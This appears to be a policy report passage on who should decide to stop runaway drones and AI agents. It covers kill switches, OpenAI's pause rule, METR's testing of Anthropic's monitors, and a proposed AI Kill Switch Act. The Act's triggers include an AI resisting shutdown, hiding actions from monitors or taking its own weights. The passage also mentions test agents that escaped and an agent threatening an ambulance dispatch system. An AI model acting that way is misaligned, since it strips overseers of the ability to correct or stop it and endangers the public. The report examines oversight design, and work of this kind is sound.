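Germany requires a higher level of approval in some emergencies. In 2013, its Federal Constitutional Court ruled that when a disaster threatens more than one of the country's states, only the federal cabinet as a whole can send in the armed forces. The defense minister cannot decide alone, even when time is short. This makes several ministers answerable for the decision, but a drone may reach its target before the cabinet can decide.

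In November 2025, the German cabinet approved an amendment to the Aviation Security Act to let soldiers fire on drones when helping the police. But officials still have to involve the soldiers in time, and police are more likely to be nearby.

Lithuania's parliament chose a simpler rule in September 2025, after Russian drones had entered from Belarus that summer. It authorized the army to shoot down any drone that violates the country's airspace, so soldiers who see a drone cross the border without permission need to establish little about its purpose. The rule is sensible for a small country next to Belarus, where minutes matter, but it would be a bad one for El Paso. Officials detected more than 27,000 drones close to the US-Mexico border in the last six months of 2024. If soldiers misjudged one in a thousand, they would make about 27 mistakes in half a year.

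### The company's switch

Nobody in government has comparable authority over a program on a company's servers, where the developer or cloud provider usually controls shutdown. Some companies sell tools for stopping agents. Axios reports that MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce, offers an "Agent Kill Switch" that can halt one request, one agent or, in an emergency, a customer's whole account. It also blocks the credentials the agent needs to continue. Salesforce claims the order holds even if the agent tries to evade it. The range of options is useful because an employee needs much less authority to stop one agent than to halt the whole account.

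After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI adopted a 30-minute pause rule that leaves its on-call staff less discretion than they had in June 2026. The alerts come from an AI monitor that reads agents' written reasoning. But an agent can do a lot in 30 minutes, and OpenAI says it eventually wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues".

Anthropic has concentrated on testing whether its monitors notice sabotage. METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring system and found several previously unknown weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. An automatic shutdown would depend on monitors like these, so the monitors need to become more reliable before anyone relies on such a shutdown.

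The American government has already stopped a commercial AI service, but only indirectly. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*. The department lifted the controls later that month. A ban on foreign users is a poor tool for a containment crisis because it would not stop a program running inside the company.

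### The AI Kill Switch Act

On July 23, 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would give the government a more direct power. The text before the U.S. House of Representatives would cover companies that operate an AI system developed with more than $100 million worth of computing, or a product that incorporates one. To be covered, a company must also let others use the system or product and, counting its affiliates, have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Those who offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use would be exempt.

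The secretary of homeland security could issue an order after determining that any of these had occurred outside structured testing:

- The system, or someone else, interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- The system did something its makers or operators did not intend, and this killed at least ten people or caused at least $100 million in economic damage.
- The system hid a capability, intention or action from a monitor or shutdown mechanism.
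- The system pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by defying instructions about critical infrastructure or gaining unauthorized access to its own weights.

The secretary would act through the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and would have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. The president would not have to approve the order.

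Any order would have to be proportionate to the incident. When writing the rules, the department would consider requiring companies to be able to respond in steps. Companies could slow the model down or limit its computing power, disable one of its capabilities, suspend it, and finally shut it down. They might also move dependent services to a backup or an earlier version. The department would have to consider whether each measure could disrupt critical infrastructure.

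A company that received an order would have to preserve the model's weights and telemetry (the records a running system produces about its own activity). It would also have to warn users where practicable and confirm that it had complied, which the department would then check. The company would have 48 hours to ask the department for reconsideration or 60 days to go to court. A request for reconsideration would not suspend the order and would fail if the secretary did not answer within five days.

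Ordinary violations could bring penalties of up to $2 million a day, and defying an emergency order up to $20 million a day. For a company that just met the threshold of $500 million in annual AI revenue, the maximum penalty for defying an order would be about 15 times its daily AI revenue. That is a strong deterrent, but the department could impose the penalty only after notice and a chance for a hearing, so it would not stop anything during the crisis.

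Supporters see the bill as a basic safeguard. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86 percent of voters supported requiring a shutdown capability. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network argues that developers who can stop their agents will release products faster and win more customers. The poll is weak evidence for this particular allocation of power, because voters can want a shutdown capability without having a view on who should use it.

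The exemption for testing is a serious weakness. The sponsors cite the Hugging Face incident as a reason for the bill, but the agents involved were part of an OpenAI test. The bill defines red-teaming, a kind of adversarial testing, as happening in a controlled environment, so a court might decide that the exemption ended when the agents got out. But the bill also exempts "other structured testing" without defining it. Congress could fix this by ending any exemption once a system affects anyone outside the test.

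The bill's process is also slow for an emergency. A company would have 15 days to report an incident after learning of it, and the secretary can't respond until someone reports it. The consultation has no time limit. But some of the triggers allow early action. A system that hides its behavior, for example, would qualify before it had hurt anyone.

Critics could fairly object that the loss-of-control trigger is too broad. Read literally, it covers unintended goals that cause no harm, so even a scheduling program with such a goal might qualify if it cost enough to build. The proportionality requirement should prevent a shutdown in that case, but companies would have to trust the department's judgment for the first days. An order to a company also achieves little if the company has lost control of the system or has already published its weights.

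The bill has not become law. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

### Four ways to allocate the decision

Governments can reserve the decision for the head of government, delegate it in advance under set conditions, leave it to the commander on the spot, or let an automatic system act. When the system to be stopped is software, the person on the spot is usually a company's on-call engineer. The entries below are judgments based on the cases in this report.

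| Who decides | Speed | Accountability | False alarms | If communications fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head of government | Often too slow | Clearest, since voters can respond | Fewest, if there is time for a briefing | Nobody can act |
| Delegate, under set conditions | Minutes | Shared by the leader who set the conditions and the officer who applied them | Depend on how well the conditions fit | The delegate can still act |
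| Commander on the spot | A minute or less | One person, often with incomplete facts | Likely, as at Fort Hancock | Can act, but without outside information |
| Automatic system | Seconds | Hard to assign | Most dangerous, since nobody checks | Works if its sensors and cutoff still do |

The attacks of September 11, 2001 show how authority held at the highest level can fail when decisions and information arrive late. Vice President Dick Cheney passed on permission to shoot down hijacked airliners shortly after 10:10 a.m. The aircraft he was hearing about, United Flight 93, had already crashed at 10:03. When the order reached the air-defense center in New York State, officers there did not relay it to the fighter pilots already in the air because they were unsure how the pilots should carry it out.

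A long chain of command is fragile even when every link is fairly reliable. If an order has to pass through five people or communication links, and each has a 95 percent chance of relaying it in time, it gets through only about 77 percent of the time. Delegating the decision to someone one link away raises that to 95 percent.

After September 11, the American government authorized two Air Force generals to order a threatening airliner shot down if there was no time to reach the president. Delegating in advance keeps much of the accountability that people want from a political decision, because the leader has to think through the conditions calmly and answer for them. But a real crisis may not match those conditions, and a rule written for hijackers gives little guidance on an empty drone with a broken antenna.

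Leaving the decision to the commander on the spot works best when that person can see the target and knows who owns it. The crews at El Paso and Fort Hancock did not know who owned their targets. A base commander also sees only part of the problem, and may save the base by bringing a drone down on the houses next to it.

False alarms are most harmful when an automatic system can destroy things, and much less so when it can only pause or prevent something. When the laser in New Mexico mistook a distant airplane for one in danger, it stopped working for a moment and puzzled its testers. If software with permission to fire had made the opposite error, it might have shot at an airliner. Automatic pauses can still do harm, for example by interrupting a hospital's systems, so their designers need to know what depends on the program being paused.

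### What nuclear delegation can teach

The United States faced a similar question early in the Cold War. If only the president could order nuclear retaliation, an enemy might be tempted to launch a surprise attack that would kill him or cut him off from his forces. In the late 1950s, President Dwight Eisenhower approved instructions that let certain senior commanders use nuclear weapons if an attack made it impossible to reach him in time. Later administrations fitted many weapons with coded locks, so that an officer who held one could not use it without a code from higher authority.

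Before a containment crisis, leaders can decide who takes over if communications fail, and engineers can build equipment that enforces the limits on their authority. For example, a data center might let its night staff pause any program but require codes from two executives before anyone can delete a program's weights.

The comparison with nuclear delegation fails in other ways. Delegation was partly meant to deter an enemy, who had to believe that killing the president would not prevent retaliation, but it can't deter a drone with a software fault. Officials may also need days to recognize a runaway AI, whereas nuclear explosions on American soil would be hard to mistake for anything else. A commander with well-protected missiles could still retaliate hours after an attack, but a runaway program may be harder to stop by then.

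The most important difference is that most useful measures against a runaway machine can be undone, while firing a nuclear weapon can't. A leader can therefore delegate those measures far more freely. A company that lets its engineers pause a system needs to trust them much less than Eisenhower had to trust his commanders with the decision to use nuclear weapons.

### Ten minutes to stop a drone

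Suppose an armed drone on a training flight stops obeying its crew and turns toward a town ten minutes away. A fighter is already in the air nearby. The drone will be over empty land until minute 7, and the fighter pilot needs a minute to shoot it down, so the order has to come by minute 6. These times are invented, but a base could measure its own in drills.

| Minute | What happens | Who acts |
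|---|---|---|
| 0 | The drone turns; the control system tries a backup link and grounds other drones with the same software | Automatic system |
| 1 | The fighter starts following, and controllers move other aircraft away | Base commander |
| 2 | Police start clearing the likely crash site | Local police, at the commander's request |
| 4 | An air-defense general has confirmation that the drone is armed, uncrewed and still not responding | General with delegated authority |
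| 6 | Last chance to order a shot over empty land | General |
| 8 | The president joins the call | President |
| 10 | The drone reaches the town | |

The automatic system, the base commander and the general could all order a shot in time. The president could not, and by minute 8 would have to choose between firing over houses and letting the drone continue. If the staff could reliably reach the president by minute 5, the president could also order a shot in time, but it isn't safe to assume they could.

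The general is the best choice here, even though he is the slowest of the three options. An automatic system could have the drone shot down in the first minute, and the base commander could in the second, but neither would save anyone the general wouldn't. Acting that early would only give up minutes in which the crew might restore the link, as the Navy did with its runaway helicopter in 2010. Authority should be delegated only as far down as the deadline requires.

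The general's instructions should include a fallback in case the telephone line is broken. If the base commander can't reach the general by minute 5, the commander may order the shot himself, provided that the drone is armed, certainly uncrewed and still heading for people. He should have to report immediately afterward, and someone outside his chain of command should review the decision.

People at the lowest levels, and in some cases machines, can have standing permission to take the measures planned for the first three minutes, because none of those measures destroys anything. The worst result of a false alarm would be some grounded drones, a few delayed flights and annoyed residents.

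Suppose an AI agent in a data center will disable a regional ambulance dispatch system in ten minutes. The on-call engineer can cut the agent's network access in the first minute and pause the agent in the second, keeping its memory and logs. If neither works, the operator can cut power to the machines running the agent at minute 8, after checking what else they run. OpenAI's 30-minute limit would be too long, so a threat to emergency services should trigger a pause immediately. Even if the AI Kill Switch Act were law, the homeland security secretary would be unlikely to learn of the problem, consult two other officials and issue an order in time.

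Much more senior people should still decide whether to delete the weights or attack the building. Once the engineer has stopped the agent, the ten-minute deadline no longer applies, and those senior people can take days to decide.
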